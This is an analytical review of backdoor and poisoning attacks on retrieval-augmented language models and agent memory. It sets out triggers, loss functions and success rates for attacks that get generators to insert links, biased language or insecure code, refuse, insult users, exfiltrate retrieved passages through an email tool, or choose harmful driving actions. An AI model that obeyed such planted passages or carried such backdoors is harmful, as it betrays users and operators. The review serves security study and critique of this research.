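TrojanRAG needs a separate set of planted passages for every question it attacks. An attacker who wants something other than a false fact may need far less text. A single instruction to insert a web link can work for every question on a topic, and ten pieces of insecure code can cover more than a thousand programming requests. Backdoored Retrievers, BiasRAG and VenomRACG each train a retriever to return such material when the trigger appears. All three leave the generator frozen, so success depends on how readily it follows instructions, repeats bias or copies insecure code from the retrieved passages.

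### Instructions attached to a topic

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model should read but not obey. It works because retrieved passages reach the generator in the same prompt as the operator's rules, and the generator is trained to follow instructions. Clop and Teglia give their attacker three possible aims: to add a link to the answer, to advertise a food delivery service with a coupon code, or to replace the answer with a fixed message, which makes the system useless to the user.

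To test the generators alone, they used 100 queries from each of three question collections and tried an instruction at every position in the list of passages, with six wordings of increasing urgency. Llama-3 followed the instruction up to 91% of the time, far more than Vicuna. More urgent wording did not consistently work better. The middle levels worked best in the first passage, and milder wording did slightly better further down the list.

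For the complete system, Clop and Teglia attached the link to questions about Alzheimer's disease and the advertisement to questions about nutrition, and left out the fixed message. The fine-tuning dataset pairs on-topic queries with one planted document. This trains the retriever to return the document, so its text only has to make the generator comply. The comparison attack, corpus poisoning without a backdoor, used a small set of passages that ChatGPT wrote to resemble the topic, each containing an instruction.

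A developer who tested the backdoored retriever on ordinary queries would probably be satisfied with its accuracy. On the medical collection NFCorpus, the top-ranked passage was relevant for 48% of queries before fine-tuning, 52% after clean fine-tuning, and 51% or 52% after poisoned fine-tuning, depending on the targeted topic. On HotpotQA, all versions scored 82%. Clop and Teglia don't report how often the planted document was retrieved for questions on other topics. If it was in the corpus during these tests, it can't have ranked first often, or the scores would have fallen.

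The table compares the two attacks when the system passes on ten passages. All figures are percentages of on-topic queries.

| Topic and corpus | Retrieved: poisoning | Retrieved: backdoor | Llama-3 success: poisoning | Llama-3 success: backdoor | Vicuna success: poisoning | Vicuna success: backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, NFCorpus | 95 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 19 | 17 |
| Alzheimer's, HotpotQA | 78 | 99 | 78 | 100 | 39 | 62 |
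| Nutrition, NFCorpus | 37 | 97 | 37 | 96 | 22 | 71 |
| Nutrition, HotpotQA | 33 | 100 | 33 | 100 | 33 | 88 |

The backdoor's added effect is easiest to see with Llama-3, which followed nearly every planted passage it received under either attack. On NFCorpus, the backdoor raised the attack success rate against Llama-3 for nutrition questions from 37% to 96%, and almost all of the gain came from retrieval. Nutrition questions share no single keyword, so an ordinary retriever often misses the planted passages. Questions about Alzheimer's disease usually name the disease, and simple poisoning already put a planted passage in the top ten for 95% of them on NFCorpus. For these questions, the backdoor did not raise the success rate against Llama-3.

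The backdoor helped even on the Alzheimer's questions when the generator received fewer passages, because it puts the planted document first. With only three passages, success on these questions was 81% with poisoning and 100% with the backdoor, for both Llama-3 and Mistral, the third generator. An attacker interested in a narrow topic with a distinctive name might still find poisoning good enough, since it doesn't require the victim to fine-tune anything. Clop and Teglia reach much the same conclusion.

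The poisoning attack also plants several passages that contain material on the topic and an instruction, while the backdoor attack plants one document with a slightly more forceful instruction. These differences hardly matter for Llama-3, but for Vicuna it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from a higher rank and how much from different wording.

Vicuna's results also suggest that compliance depends on what the attacker asks for. With the backdoored retriever on NFCorpus and ten passages, Vicuna inserted the link in 17% of the cases where it received the planted document, but gave the advertisement in 73%. On HotpotQA the rates were 63% and 88%. Clop and Teglia suggest that fit with the topic is a factor, which could explain the difference, since an offer of healthy meals suits a question about nutrition. But each topic was tested with only one kind of request. Testing the advertisement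 on Alzheimer's questions and the link on nutrition questions would separate the effect of the request from that of the topic.

If Clop and Teglia are right that an instruction works better when it fits the subject of the question, the choice of trigger also affects compliance. The earlier retriever backdoor by Long and colleagues responds to grammatical mistakes, which can occur in a question about anything. Clop and Teglia expect instructions to work less well with that trigger, because the attacker can't match them to the subject in advance.

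Later work summarised in *Backdoor in the Loop* uses an edited retriever to weaken the generator's own checking of evidence.

### Bias attached to a social group

Retrieved documents can bias the output without containing an instruction, because the generator is designed to reflect what it reads. Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, gave several generators document collections with controlled amounts of stereotyped content. The generated text often amplified the bias in the documents, even when the language model showed little bias by itself.

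BiasRAG tries to make this happen in response to a trigger. In the experiments of Bagwe and colleagues, the trigger is a short token appended to the query, and it should work only when the query concerns a chosen social group. The researchers also allow the trigger to be an ordinary phrase, which more users would activate by accident.

The attack has two phases. The first tampers with the query encoder before the victim downloads it, while the document encoder stays fixed. For a query about the target group with the trigger, the training loss is

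$$L_T = -\log \frac{e^{q_t \cdot b}}{e^{q_t \cdot b} + e^{q_t \cdot d^+} + \sum_{d^-} e^{q_t \cdot d^-}}$$

Here $q_t$ is the vector of the triggered query, $b$ is the vector of words that express the chosen bias, $d^+$ is the passage that answers the query, and the $d^-$ are irrelevant passages. This is the contrastive loss with the bias words in place of the correct match. It treats $d^+$ as a wrong answer, so training pushes the triggered query away from it.

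Two further losses limit the damage. For the target group without the trigger, the proper passage is the match and the bias words are among the wrong answers. For other groups with the trigger, the proper passage is again the match. The encoder minimises

$$L_T + \lambda_N L_N + \lambda_C L_C$$

where $L_N$ covers the other groups, $L_C$ covers the clean queries, and both weights lie between 0 and 1.

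Suppose the trigger barely affects the encoder at first, and a query's dot product is 2 with its proper passage and 0 with both the bias words and one irrelevant passage. The clean query's loss is then 0.24, because the proper passage gets 79% of the softmax probability. The triggered query's loss is 2.24, because the bias words get only 11%. The two queries differ only in the trigger token, so the encoder can reduce the larger loss without increasing the smaller one only by learning to respond to that token.

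In the second phase, the attacker plants documents after the victim has deployed the system. The attacker uses a search procedure to find readable text that is close to the group's queries in general and makes the system's final answers more biased, so they don't need to know individual questions. The published formula selects the text with the lowest bias score, which is the opposite of the stated aim and presumably a mistake.

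### Counting biased words

The main measure compares the attacked system with a clean one:

$$\text{success} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left(I_a(x) - I_c(x)\right)$$

For each query $x$, $I_a(x)$ is 1 if the attacked system's answer contains any word from a list of bias words, and 0 otherwise. $I_c(x)$ is defined the same way for the clean system. Subtracting the clean result is sensible because retrieval can worsen bias without an attacker. *No Free Lunch* (2024) reports that RAG can undermine a model's fairness even when the dataset is clean.

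The word list is a weaker part of the method. An answer counts as stereotypical if it contains even one word from the appendix's list, which includes "honest", "friendly" and "working". Bagwe and colleagues report a difference of 85.24% for stereotypes about the target religious group, which is possible only if fewer than 15% of the clean answers contained a listed word. That seems unlikely, given how many common adjectives are on the list. The experiments may have used a shorter list for each group, as the paper's case study does. The researchers acknowledge that human ratings would have given a more nuanced picture.

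The main tests used DPR as the retriever and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the generator, with 5% of the retriever's training data poisoned. On BOLD, a collection of prompts for open-ended writing, the attack's success rate was 90.05% for the target group and 6.92% for other groups. On the BBQ questions, the rates were 75.09% and 12.67%. Across religion, gender, age and race, and for stereotyped, toxic and derogatory language, the success rate for the target group ranged from 68% to 89%. Across four generators, it ranged from 64% for GPT-2 to 85% for LLaMA-2.

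For prompts about the target group without the trigger, Bagwe and colleagues report 22.02% on BOLD and 15.19% on BBQ. If these figures count biased answers, as the paper's text suggests, the backdoor is not well hidden, because about a fifth of the BOLD writing prompts about the group would produce biased language even without the trigger, where the original system would not. But it is unclear what the measure means, because in another experiment the researchers report 87.10% on it for an unmodified system, which should score zero by the formula above when compared with itself.

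Retrieval doesn't fully account for the success rates either. A planted document reached the top five for 73.5% of triggered religion queries, yet success for the religious target group was between 83% and 89%. Even if the generator complied whenever a planted document was retrieved, biased words would have to appear in 36% to 57% of the other cases. The ordinary corpus is one likely source. For BBQ, Bagwe and colleagues built it partly from questions paired with biased answers, so a retriever that favors bias words could find suitable text that the attacker had not planted.

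An ablation test supports the same conclusion. The tampered encoder still achieved 61.29% success without the planted documents, and the planted documents achieved 59.20% with an untampered encoder. Bias is a broad target, so many existing passages can serve it, whereas a particular web link has to come from the attacker.

The researchers put the loss of usefulness at less than 0.6%, but their own results show accuracy falling from 85.43% to 83.21% on the writing task and from 78.93% to 71.12% on the questions. The retriever's top five results included a relevant passage for 82.19% of clean queries, down from 90.22%. A team that compared the downloaded encoder with a clean one on its own data could well notice an eight-point drop.

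BiasRAG also scored far above two adapted rivals on the writing task, where TrojanRAG reached 24.60% and PoisonedRAG 13.84%. Both rivals were originally built to produce false answers, and Bagwe and colleagues describe TrojanRAG as having a backdoored generator, although Cheng and colleagues left its generator frozen. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the original designs compare. Attackers can also introduce bias without tampering with the retriever. Tran and colleagues describe the BRRA attack, which plants plausible biased documents and then adds more based on the biased answers that result. Chaudhari and colleagues also include biased opinions among Phantom's aims.

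The claim that the backdoor persists through further training rests on tests of ten and twenty fine-tuning steps, whereas real fine-tuning often runs for thousands. The backdoor's success rate was 59.21% after ten steps and 60.10% after twenty. Bagwe and colleagues treat this as stability, but both rates are about a third below the 90.05% in their main experiment.

### Insecure code for common requests

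VenomRACG's triggers are three common words in programmers' requests, each tested with a separate retriever. An ordinary user sets off the backdoor without knowing it, and the attacker hopes the programming assistant will then write code with a security flaw, such as one that lets outsiders read restricted files.

The retriever is CodeBERT, a model trained on both English and program code. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on CodeSearchNet, which has 412,178 training pairs of descriptions and matching Python code. Where a description contained the trigger word, they changed a name inside the matching code to a chosen marker. The code in these pairs is otherwise normal. The retriever learns to connect the trigger word with the marker, and the attacker can later put the marker into any insecure code. Because training is separate from planting the insecure code, the attacker doesn't have to write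 a passage for each request, as TrojanRAG requires.

The connection formed best when the change disturbed the code's meaning. In one comparison, planted code reached the top ten for 63.70% of triggered queries. The rate was 28.20% when the altered code stayed closer to its original meaning, probably because the retriever could still match by meaning and ignore the marker.

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues planted ten pieces of real vulnerable code in a corpus of about 22,000, or less than 0.05%. They tested an attacker who can see the corpus and one who must guess its contents from public code. The generators, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, received the top ten search results. The table gives the range of results across the three trigger words and both kinds of attacker. It also includes two earlier attacks on code search, DeadCode and BadCode, with the same number of planted pieces. Vulnerable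 output is the share of triggered queries for which the generator wrote code that a language model judged insecure.

| Attack | Planted code in top 5 | Planted code in top 10 | GPT-4o vulnerable output | DeepSeek-R1 vulnerable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 17.56% | 7.56% |
| DeadCode | 0.69–3.71% | 1.47–9.63% | 18.22–25.50% | 18.99–27.84% |
| BadCode | 0.23–2.30% | 0.41–4.02% | 20.71–26.37% | 18.39–22.62% |
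| VenomRACG | 36.64–51.29% | 51.18–66.06% | 29.49–41.44% | 24.41–42.21% |

The abstract's two headline figures, 51.29% for retrieval and over 40% for vulnerable code, both come from the trigger word that worked best. Li and colleagues attribute the first figure to an attacker who can see the corpus, but their results table lists it under the attacker who can't. The attacker who couldn't see the corpus did better for two of the three trigger words. With only ten pieces of code planted, the choice of code may matter more than knowledge of the corpus.

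VenomRACG's retrieval success is described as up to 15 times that of the baselines. For the top ten results, the ratios in the table range from about 6 to about 125, depending on the trigger word and the baseline, so 15 is not an upper limit. The ratios are unstable because the baselines succeed so rarely. The tests may also have used different sets of queries. For one trigger word, all of VenomRACG's retrieval rates are whole multiples of 1/254, which suggests 254 queries, but the 0.17% reported for DeadCode on that word would be less than half a query out of 254.

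Planting more code made the attack stronger. With one trigger word and an attacker who could see the whole corpus, planted code reached the top ten results for 18.80% of queries when one piece was planted, 63.70% with ten pieces and 92.26% with a hundred. Choosing the ten pieces at random instead of by similarity to the corpus lowered the rate only to 54.50%. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the retriever's training, although Li and colleagues don't report testing the same planted code with an untampered retriever.

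On queries without the trigger word, VenomRACG's retriever appeared to do better than the clean one. Its mean reciprocal rank was between 0.657 and 0.669, compared with 0.614 for the clean retriever. This measure averages a score for each query, which is 1 when the correct code comes first, 0.5 when it comes second, 0.33 when it comes third, and so on. Li and colleagues suggest that the backdoor sharpens the boundary between triggered and other queries. But DeadCode also scored above the clean retriever, so the clean retriever may simply have been tested on harder queries. The generated code was about as close to the reference solutions as before.

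### From retrieved flaws to written flaws

Vulnerable output rises much less than retrieval does. Li and colleagues describe it as almost double the baselines, but the ratio varies from 1.1 to 2.2 across trigger words, generators and attackers. The two measures differ because a generator may not use retrieved insecure code, and it can also write insecure code that nobody planted.

In one BadCode test, planted code reached the top ten for only 0.87% of queries, yet GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code for 26.37%, so nearly all of those flaws must have had another source. The rate is also almost nine points above the 17.56% in the system without an attack. Requests containing the trigger word may call for riskier code than average, or the altered retriever may have supplied poorer examples. In either case, the result without an attack is too low a baseline, and BadCode or DeadCode on the same trigger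 word is a fairer one.

With that baseline, the formula for attack success gives a rough compliance rate. If $V$ is the share of vulnerable output, $r$ the retrieval rate and $b$ the share of vulnerable output when no planted code arrives, then

$$c = \frac{V-(1-r)\,b}{r}$$

For the trigger word behind the headline figures, $V$ is 0.4144. The generator received ten results, so the correct $r$ is the top-ten rate, 0.6606. BadCode's 0.2071 can stand in for $b$, since its planted code was almost never retrieved. This gives a compliance rate of 52%, well below the roughly 78% estimated from the two headline figures. On this estimate, planted code that reached GPT-4o raised the chance of a flaw from about 21% to 52%, which is still a serious effect.

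These numbers also depend on the judge, which was DeepSeek-R1, one of the two generators under test. To check it, Li and colleagues had two experienced programmers review 100 pieces of GPT-4o's code. The judge caught 71.2% of the pieces that the reviewers considered vulnerable and correctly cleared 77.1% of the safe ones. If those rates held everywhere and a share $p$ of the code was really vulnerable, the judge would report

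$$0.712\,p + 0.229\,(1-p) = 0.229 + 0.483\,p$$

If the judge's error rates were the same throughout, it would report 22.9% vulnerable code even if every piece were safe, about as much as the baseline attacks produced. A true difference of 10 points between two systems would show up as about 5, so the study may understate how much VenomRACG adds. But the system without an attack scored below 22.9% with both generators, so the error rates can't have been constant.

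The sample looks unusual. The reported percentages imply that the reviewers found 52 of the 100 pieces of code vulnerable and the judge flagged 48, but in the main results for the same trigger word and attacker, the judge flagged only 29.51% of GPT-4o's code. Li and colleagues don't explain the gap.

The compliance rate of roughly half is well below the near-perfect rate at which Llama-3 follows an instruction. The generators differ, so the comparison is loose, but the kind of target output probably explains part of the gap. An instruction states what the model should do, whereas a piece of insecure code is only one of up to ten examples, and it will often have little to do with the task because only ten pieces are planted for a whole class of requests.

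## Can one passage control both steps without any retraining?

TrojanRAG, BiasRAG and VenomRACG all require the victim to install a tampered retriever. An attacker who can only add text to the corpus cannot change the models, but in published experiments a single passage has still controlled both retrieval and generation. The passage usually was not retrieved without a trigger. How often the attack works depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the victim's models.

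### Two conditions, two parts

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived the retrieval and generation conditions that a planted passage must meet, although their attack has no trigger. Their generation condition requires the generator to give the false answer when the passage is its only context. This is easier than in real use, where other passages may contradict the planted one, but it lets the attacker check a passage without seeing the rest of the corpus.

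The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would rank at the top, but it contains no false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from two parts. The first is about 30 words supporting the false answer. The attacker gets this text from a language model by the same trial and error as in TrojanRAG, which took one to three attempts on average in their tests. The second part brings the passage close to the question. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the question itself, while one with the retriever's weights can refine the wording using gradients, which measure how small changes to the text affect its score.

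The experiments used 100 factual questions from each of three datasets. For each question, the attacker planted five passages and the retriever returned five. The table gives percentages with Google's PaLM 2 as the generator. "Share" is the average percentage of retrieved passages that the attacker had planted.

| Planted text | Natural Questions: share | Natural Questions: success | HotpotQA: share | HotpotQA: success | MS MARCO: share | MS MARCO: success |
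|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100 | 3 | 100 | 6 | 100 | 2 |
| False text only | 48 | 69 | 99 | 100 | 36 | 57 |
| Both parts, retriever unknown | 96 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 89 | 91 |
| Both parts, retriever known | 100 | 97 | 100 | 94 | 94 | 90 |

The first row shows perfect retrieval with almost no effect on the answer. More surprisingly, the second row shows that the false text alone succeeded on every HotpotQA question, so the part meant for the retriever added nothing there. HotpotQA questions tend to name several specific things, so a text that answers such a question probably already resembles it. The retrieval part mattered much more on the other two datasets.

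Knowledge of the retriever helped the attacker slightly with retrieval but did not improve the final success rate. Zou and colleagues suspect that wording tuned to the retriever slightly damages the text's meaning, and that a plain copy of the question helps both the retriever and the generator. The version that needs no knowledge of the retriever succeeded on 88% to 99% of questions across eight generators, including GPT-4, and on at least 94% with a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

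The attacker must plant five passages for each chosen question, so a hundred questions take 500. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one passage per question, but the total still grows with the number of questions. Planted passages also work when a chosen question is reworded. When GPT-4 rephrased the Natural Questions items, the attack still succeeded 87% of the time. The passages have little effect on other questions. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 of these, and the system retrieved a planted passage for only 0.3% of them, with no change to any answer.

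### Phantom's retrieval loss

Phantom replaces the fixed question with a trigger that can appear in any question. Chaudhari and colleagues, at Northeastern University and Google DeepMind, use names that people type naturally, such as those of brands and celebrities. The attacker collects $n$ ordinary queries, makes a copy of each with the trigger appended, and adjusts the wording of one part of the passage to make this loss small:

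$$L_{\mathrm{ret}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{sim}(p,\,q_j) - \mathrm{sim}(p,\,q_j\oplus t)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the planted passage, $q_j$ is an ordinary query, $q_j \oplus t$ is the same query with the trigger, and sim measures how similar their vectors are. The first term is the passage's similarity to queries without the trigger, which should be low. The second term subtracts its similarity to queries with the trigger, which should be high. Contrastive training has a similar purpose but changes the retriever's weights instead of the passage.

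If sim is a dot product and $E$ stands for the retriever's vectors, the loss simplifies to

$$L_{\mathrm{ret}} = -\,E(p)\cdot m, \qquad m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[E(q_j\oplus t) - E(q_j)\Big]$$

The vector $m$ is the average shift that the trigger causes, so the attacker looks for a passage that lies in the direction the trigger already moves queries. If a trigger word hardly moves them, $m$ is close to zero and the attacker has little to exploit.

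Chaudhari and colleagues found much the same when they tried 198 candidate words. The attack succeeded more than once for roughly half of them. They could predict reasonably well which words would work from the distance between the average vector of queries containing the word and the average vector of queries without it. Passages that simply repeated the trigger many times never reached the top five.

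The loss has no term for the other passages in the corpus, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the planted passage is retrieved. Suppose adding a name to the question about returning boots moves its vector from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8). A planted passage at (−0.6, 0.8) would go from a score of 0 to 0.28, for a loss of −0.28. One at (0, 1) would go from 0.60 to 0.80, for a loss of −0.20. The first passage has the lower loss, but with the trigger present it scores far below the returns policy at (0.6, 0.8), which scores 1.

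Retrieval worked well with Contriever, a publicly available retriever, on the more than eight million passages of MS MARCO. For the six triggers in the main tests, the planted passage was not in the top five results for 0% to 10.7% of triggered queries. Each test used 25 real queries that contained the trigger, repeated over three runs. With DPR, the retriever that TrojanRAG used by default, the passage was not in the top five for 29% to 62% of queries.

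The passage has to fit the particular retriever. One written for Contriever reached the top five only 16% of the time with a fine-tuned version of the same model, and never with two other retrievers, DPR and ANCE. Changing the corpus mattered far less. A passage prepared with MS MARCO reached the top five every time in the Natural Questions corpus. Phantom's attacker therefore needs to know which retriever the victim uses but not what else is in the corpus.

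### What the generator is supposed to do

The rest of the passage holds a plain instruction and, where the generator resists it, a further piece of text fitted to that generator. The objective of this second stage is to make the reply begin with words the attacker has chosen:

$$L_{\mathrm{gen}} = -\sum_{j}\log \Pr(o \mid q_j, P_j)$$

Here $o$ is the chosen opening, $q_j$ is a query with the trigger, and $P_j$ is the set of retrieved passages, including the planted one. The sum runs over several queries because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. A model usually continues a reply in the way it began, so the attacker can target only the opening.

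Chaudhari and colleagues tested five attacker goals: making the generator refuse to answer, express hatred of the person or brand named in the query, insult or threaten the user, reveal the retrieved passages, and use an email tool to send those passages to the attacker. The table covers the first two goals, each with three triggers. The ranges are percentages of triggered queries.

| Generator | Refusal: no attack | Refusal: Phantom | Hostile opinion: no attack | Hostile opinion: Phantom |
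|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 51–52 | 87–93 | 0 | 80–91 |
| Vicuna-7B | 13–33 | 88–100 | 0 | 81–89 |
| Gemma-7B | 49–57 | 67–85 | 0 | 83–84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7–19 | 75–93 | 0 | 85–96 |

The results for hostile opinions are more convincing because no generator expressed them without the attack. Dividing each success rate by its retrieval rate gives a compliance rate between 85% and 100%. But some of these successes are mild, because Llama-3 often opened with the hostile sentence and then answered the question properly.

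Refusals are harder to interpret because both Gemma models declined about half of the questions without any attack. For one trigger, Phantom raised Gemma-7B's refusal rate only from 57.3% to 66.7%. With Gemma-2B, one refusal rate (93.3%) is higher than the corresponding retrieval rate (90.7%), so the planted passage cannot have caused all of those refusals.

Gemma-2B and Llama-3 expressed the hostile opinion in response to the plain instruction. Vicuna and Gemma-7B often didn't, and adding the fitted text raised the attack's success rate on those two models by an average of about 38 points. Safety training was more effective against the more harmful aims. The plain instruction never produced an insult from Vicuna or a death threat from Llama-3, and even after a much longer search, the attack succeeded for 52% of queries on Vicuna and 28% on Llama-3. Llama-3 misused the email tool for 55%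 of queries without the fitted text and 64% with it. When the aim was to reveal retrieved passages, the Vicuna models reproduced much more of the original text than Gemma or Llama-3 did.

Phantom fits the retriever's part of the passage first. Adding the generator's part then changes the passage's vector, which could undo some of that fitting. *Joint-GCG* tries to avoid this problem. Chaudhari and colleagues report one retrieval failure rate per trigger for all four generators, but Vicuna and Gemma-7B received a longer passage in the opinion tests, so it is unclear whether those rates describe every finished passage.

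### Closed models and Chat with RTX

Text fitted to one generator doesn't transfer well to another. Averaged over three triggers, a passage fitted to Vicuna made Gemma-7B express the hostile opinion for 40% of queries, compared with 44% for the plain instruction alone. A passage fitted to Gemma-7B made Vicuna do so for 33% of queries, compared with 48% for the plain instruction. An attacker who doesn't know the generator would have done better to leave the fitted text out.

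Chaudhari and colleagues did leave it out when they tested two closed OpenAI models, whose weights they couldn't access. They tested only refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 51% to 68% of triggered queries, and GPT-4 refused 11% to 25%. The paper doesn't report how often either model refused without the attack. The small models refused 7% to 57% of the time without it, so the passage could have caused very few of GPT-4's refusals. Both OpenAI models are also several generations old.

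The researchers also attacked Chat with RTX, an Nvidia program that runs a complete retrieval system on the user's computer. They fitted a passage to Contriever and added it as one file. The passage contained only a plain instruction for the generator, a compressed version of Mistral 7B. In the program's default collection of gaming articles, the passage ranked first for a query containing the trigger, and the reply began with the hostile opinion. In a second test, on about 50,000 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, a query containing a common word made the program print the emails it had retrieved. A query without that word did not retrieve the planted file.

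This shows that the attack can work on a released product, but the paper gives only example conversations and no success rate, so we can't tell how often it works. The passage's transfer is surprising because it never reached the top five with DPR or ANCE. Both collections were far smaller than MS MARCO, so the passage competed with fewer others. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the program's retriever as undisclosed, but Zou and colleagues identify the default as UAE-Large-V1, which anyone can download. If Zou and colleagues are right, an attacker could have fitted the passage to the correct retriever from the start. The Phantom team reported the attack to Nvidia.

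Chaudhari and colleagues cite BadRAG (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) as concurrent work that covers some of Phantom's aims. They claim to be the first to use natural triggers for a wide range of aims, including those that require overcoming a model's safety training.

### Choosing the trigger to suit the retriever

Phantom starts with a trigger and searches for a passage that matches it. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) instead searches for a trigger that moves queries to an otherwise empty part of the embedding space.

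The attack targets agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out actions. Many agents keep a memory of earlier requests and how they handled them. When a new request arrives, the retriever finds the most similar earlier ones, and the generator uses them as examples. The attacker adds entries to this memory that pair a request containing the trigger with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop for a driving agent.

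Two losses guide the search for the trigger $t$. Let $Q$ be a sample of ordinary queries, $c_1$ to $c_N$ the centres of the clusters that ordinary stored requests form, and $\bar{e}_t$ the average vector of the triggered queries:

$$L_{\mathrm{uni}} = -\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus t) - c_n\rVert$$

$$L_{\mathrm{cpt}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus t) - \bar{e}_t\rVert$$

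The uniqueness loss is low when triggered queries lie far from ordinary queries and entries, and the compactness loss is low when triggered queries lie close together. The planted entries also contain the trigger, so they fall into the same remote cluster and become the nearest neighbours of any triggered query. Two constraints keep the trigger readable and make the generator likely to choose the harmful action.

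Both losses improve retrieval. Without the uniqueness loss, retrieval success fell from 80% to 57% for the driving agent and from 66% to 26% for an agent that answers questions. Without the compactness loss, it fell to 63% and 39%. With a single planted entry, retrieval success averaged 62%. Unlike Phantom's passages, the trigger transferred fairly well between retrievers, including a closed one from OpenAI, probably because the query and the planted entry both contain the exact trigger and most retrievers place texts with shared wording close together.

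The abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, but that figure matches the retrieval rate. Averaged over three agents, two generators and two types of retriever, 81.2% of triggered queries retrieved only planted entries. In those cases the agent chose the harmful action 59.4% of the time, and 62.6% of all triggered queries led to the final harm, such as a collision. The abstract also says that planted entries made up less than 0.1% of the memory. That is true for the driving agent (20 entries in 23,000) and the question-answering agent (4 in 10,000), but the health-records agent had 2 in about 700, or nearly 0.3%.

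Even the 62.6% probably overstates the attack. Multiplying the first two averages gives 48%, so a good part of the final harm must have arisen some other way. Some may have come from queries for which only some of the retrieved entries were planted, and some from ordinary failure. In one configuration, the health-records agent took the harmful action in only 7.7% of successful retrievals, yet the attack counted as successful for 68.9% of queries. That agent got only 32.8% of its tasks right without any attack. A rival attack on the question-answering agent almost never retrieved its planted entries and still scored 45.1%. Chen and colleagues don't report a rate of final harm for agents that weren't attacked.

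AgentPoison has two practical limits. An ordinary user is unlikely to type an optimised trigger by chance, so the attacker must get it into the query. The attacker also has to write to the agent's memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of poisoning, models a more indirect route into memory. The attacker alters something the agent observes in one session, the memory system stores it, and the agent retrieves it in a later one.

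### Moving the trigger to the prompt

PR-Attack, the design by Jiao and colleagues, returns to questions chosen in advance and puts the trigger in the prompt, so retrieval no longer depends on it. In simplified form, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,\{\Gamma_i\}}\;\sum_i\Big[-\log p(R_i^{*}\mid Q_i,T_i,t,\theta)-\log p(R_i\mid Q_i,T_i,\theta)-\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(Q_i,\Gamma_i)\Big]$$

where each $T_i$ must be the top-k passages for question $Q_i$ in the poisoned corpus. That requirement is the inner problem. $\Gamma_i$ is the planted passage for the question, and $\theta$ is the adjustable part of the prompt. The first term rewards the false answer $R_i^{*}$ when the trigger $t$ is in the prompt, and the second rewards the correct answer $R_i$ when it isn't. The third keeps the passage close to its question so that the retriever finds it. The method improves the passages with the prompt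 fixed, then the prompt with the passages fixed, and repeats.

Jiao and colleagues limited the attack to one passage of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question. On six open models with seven billion parameters or fewer, the false answer appeared for 91% to 100% of the questions when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the system answered 84% to 97% correctly, compared with 62% to 92% for a system that had not been attacked. The second term trains the prompt to produce correct answers to these same questions, which would explain the higher accuracy. The accuracy figures appear to cover only the target questions, so they provide little evidence of how the altered prompt affects answers to other questions.

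The paper also claims a theoretical guarantee for its method. The guarantee concerns the amount of computation for a given number of rounds, not whether the attack will succeed.

A larger doubt is whether the prompt could reach the victim through the online marketplaces that Jiao and colleagues have in mind, which sell prompts as text. The adjustable part in PR-Attack is a "soft prompt", a set of 15 vectors that are tuned by gradient descent and need not correspond to any words. A buyer couldn't paste it into a chat window and would normally have to run the model on their own hardware. The scenario fits a company that supplies a customised model better than a seller of prompts.

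### What the attacker needs

| Attack | Access to the retriever | Access to the generator | Planted text | Control of the prompt | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | none, or gradients in a second version | none | five passages per question | no | whenever someone asks a chosen question |
| Phantom | gradients | none if the model obeys a plain instruction, otherwise gradients | one passage | no | for any query with the trigger |
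| AgentPoison | gradients, from the victim's retriever or a similar one | outputs | 2 to 20 entries in the tests | no | for any query with the trigger |
| PR-Attack | similarity scores | gradients | one passage per question | yes | for a chosen question, with the trigger in the prompt |

All four need write access to the corpus or memory. Retriever gradients are often easy to get, because many systems use a retriever that anyone can download. Generator gradients are harder to get when the victim uses a closed model. PR-Attack also requires a copy of the victim's corpus or a good substitute, because it recomputes the top-k passages in every round. Its threat model doesn't list this requirement.

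### Is it still a backdoor if nobody trained anything?

In a conventional backdoor, training teaches a model to link a trigger to an output, and the link is stored in the model's weights. Phantom's retriever has no such link in its weights. It reacts to the trigger as any useful retriever must, since questions about different companies should retrieve different passages. The planted passage makes this normal reaction harmful. The link between trigger and output is then stored in the corpus, which is as much a part of the running system as the weights are.

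This use of "backdoor" is arguably too broad. PoisonedRAG's effect is also conditional, because it appears for a chosen question and almost never for others, so PoisonedRAG is a backdoor too if a whole question can be a trigger. Phantom is still usefully different because its trigger works in questions the attacker has never seen, and its loss explicitly lowers the passage's similarity to queries without the trigger. A passage that is merely about a topic is not optimized to avoid retrieval for other queries.

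Not every design here avoids training entirely. PR-Attack keeps both models' weights fixed, but it trains its soft prompt by gradient descent.

Deleting Phantom's passage removes the backdoor, but deleting TrojanRAG's passages leaves a retriever that still reacts abnormally to the trigger, which an attacker who regains write access to the corpus could exploit. An operator might also disable Phantom by accident, since a routine switch from Contriever to DPR would have been enough to keep its passage out of the top five.

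## What changes when the generator itself is backdoored?

An attacker who tampers only with retrieval still depends on how an untampered generator responds to a planted passage. Training the generator gives the attacker control over that response, which can be used to steal private documents from the victim's corpus. In this attack, the retriever works normally and finds the right passages, but if the query contains the trigger, the generator outputs the passages instead of using them to answer the query.

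With $t$ for the trigger and $y$ for the ordinary answer, the attacker wants

$$F(q, R(q,\mathcal{D}), P) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } t \notin q \\ R(q,\mathcal{D}) & \text{if } t \in q \end{cases}$$

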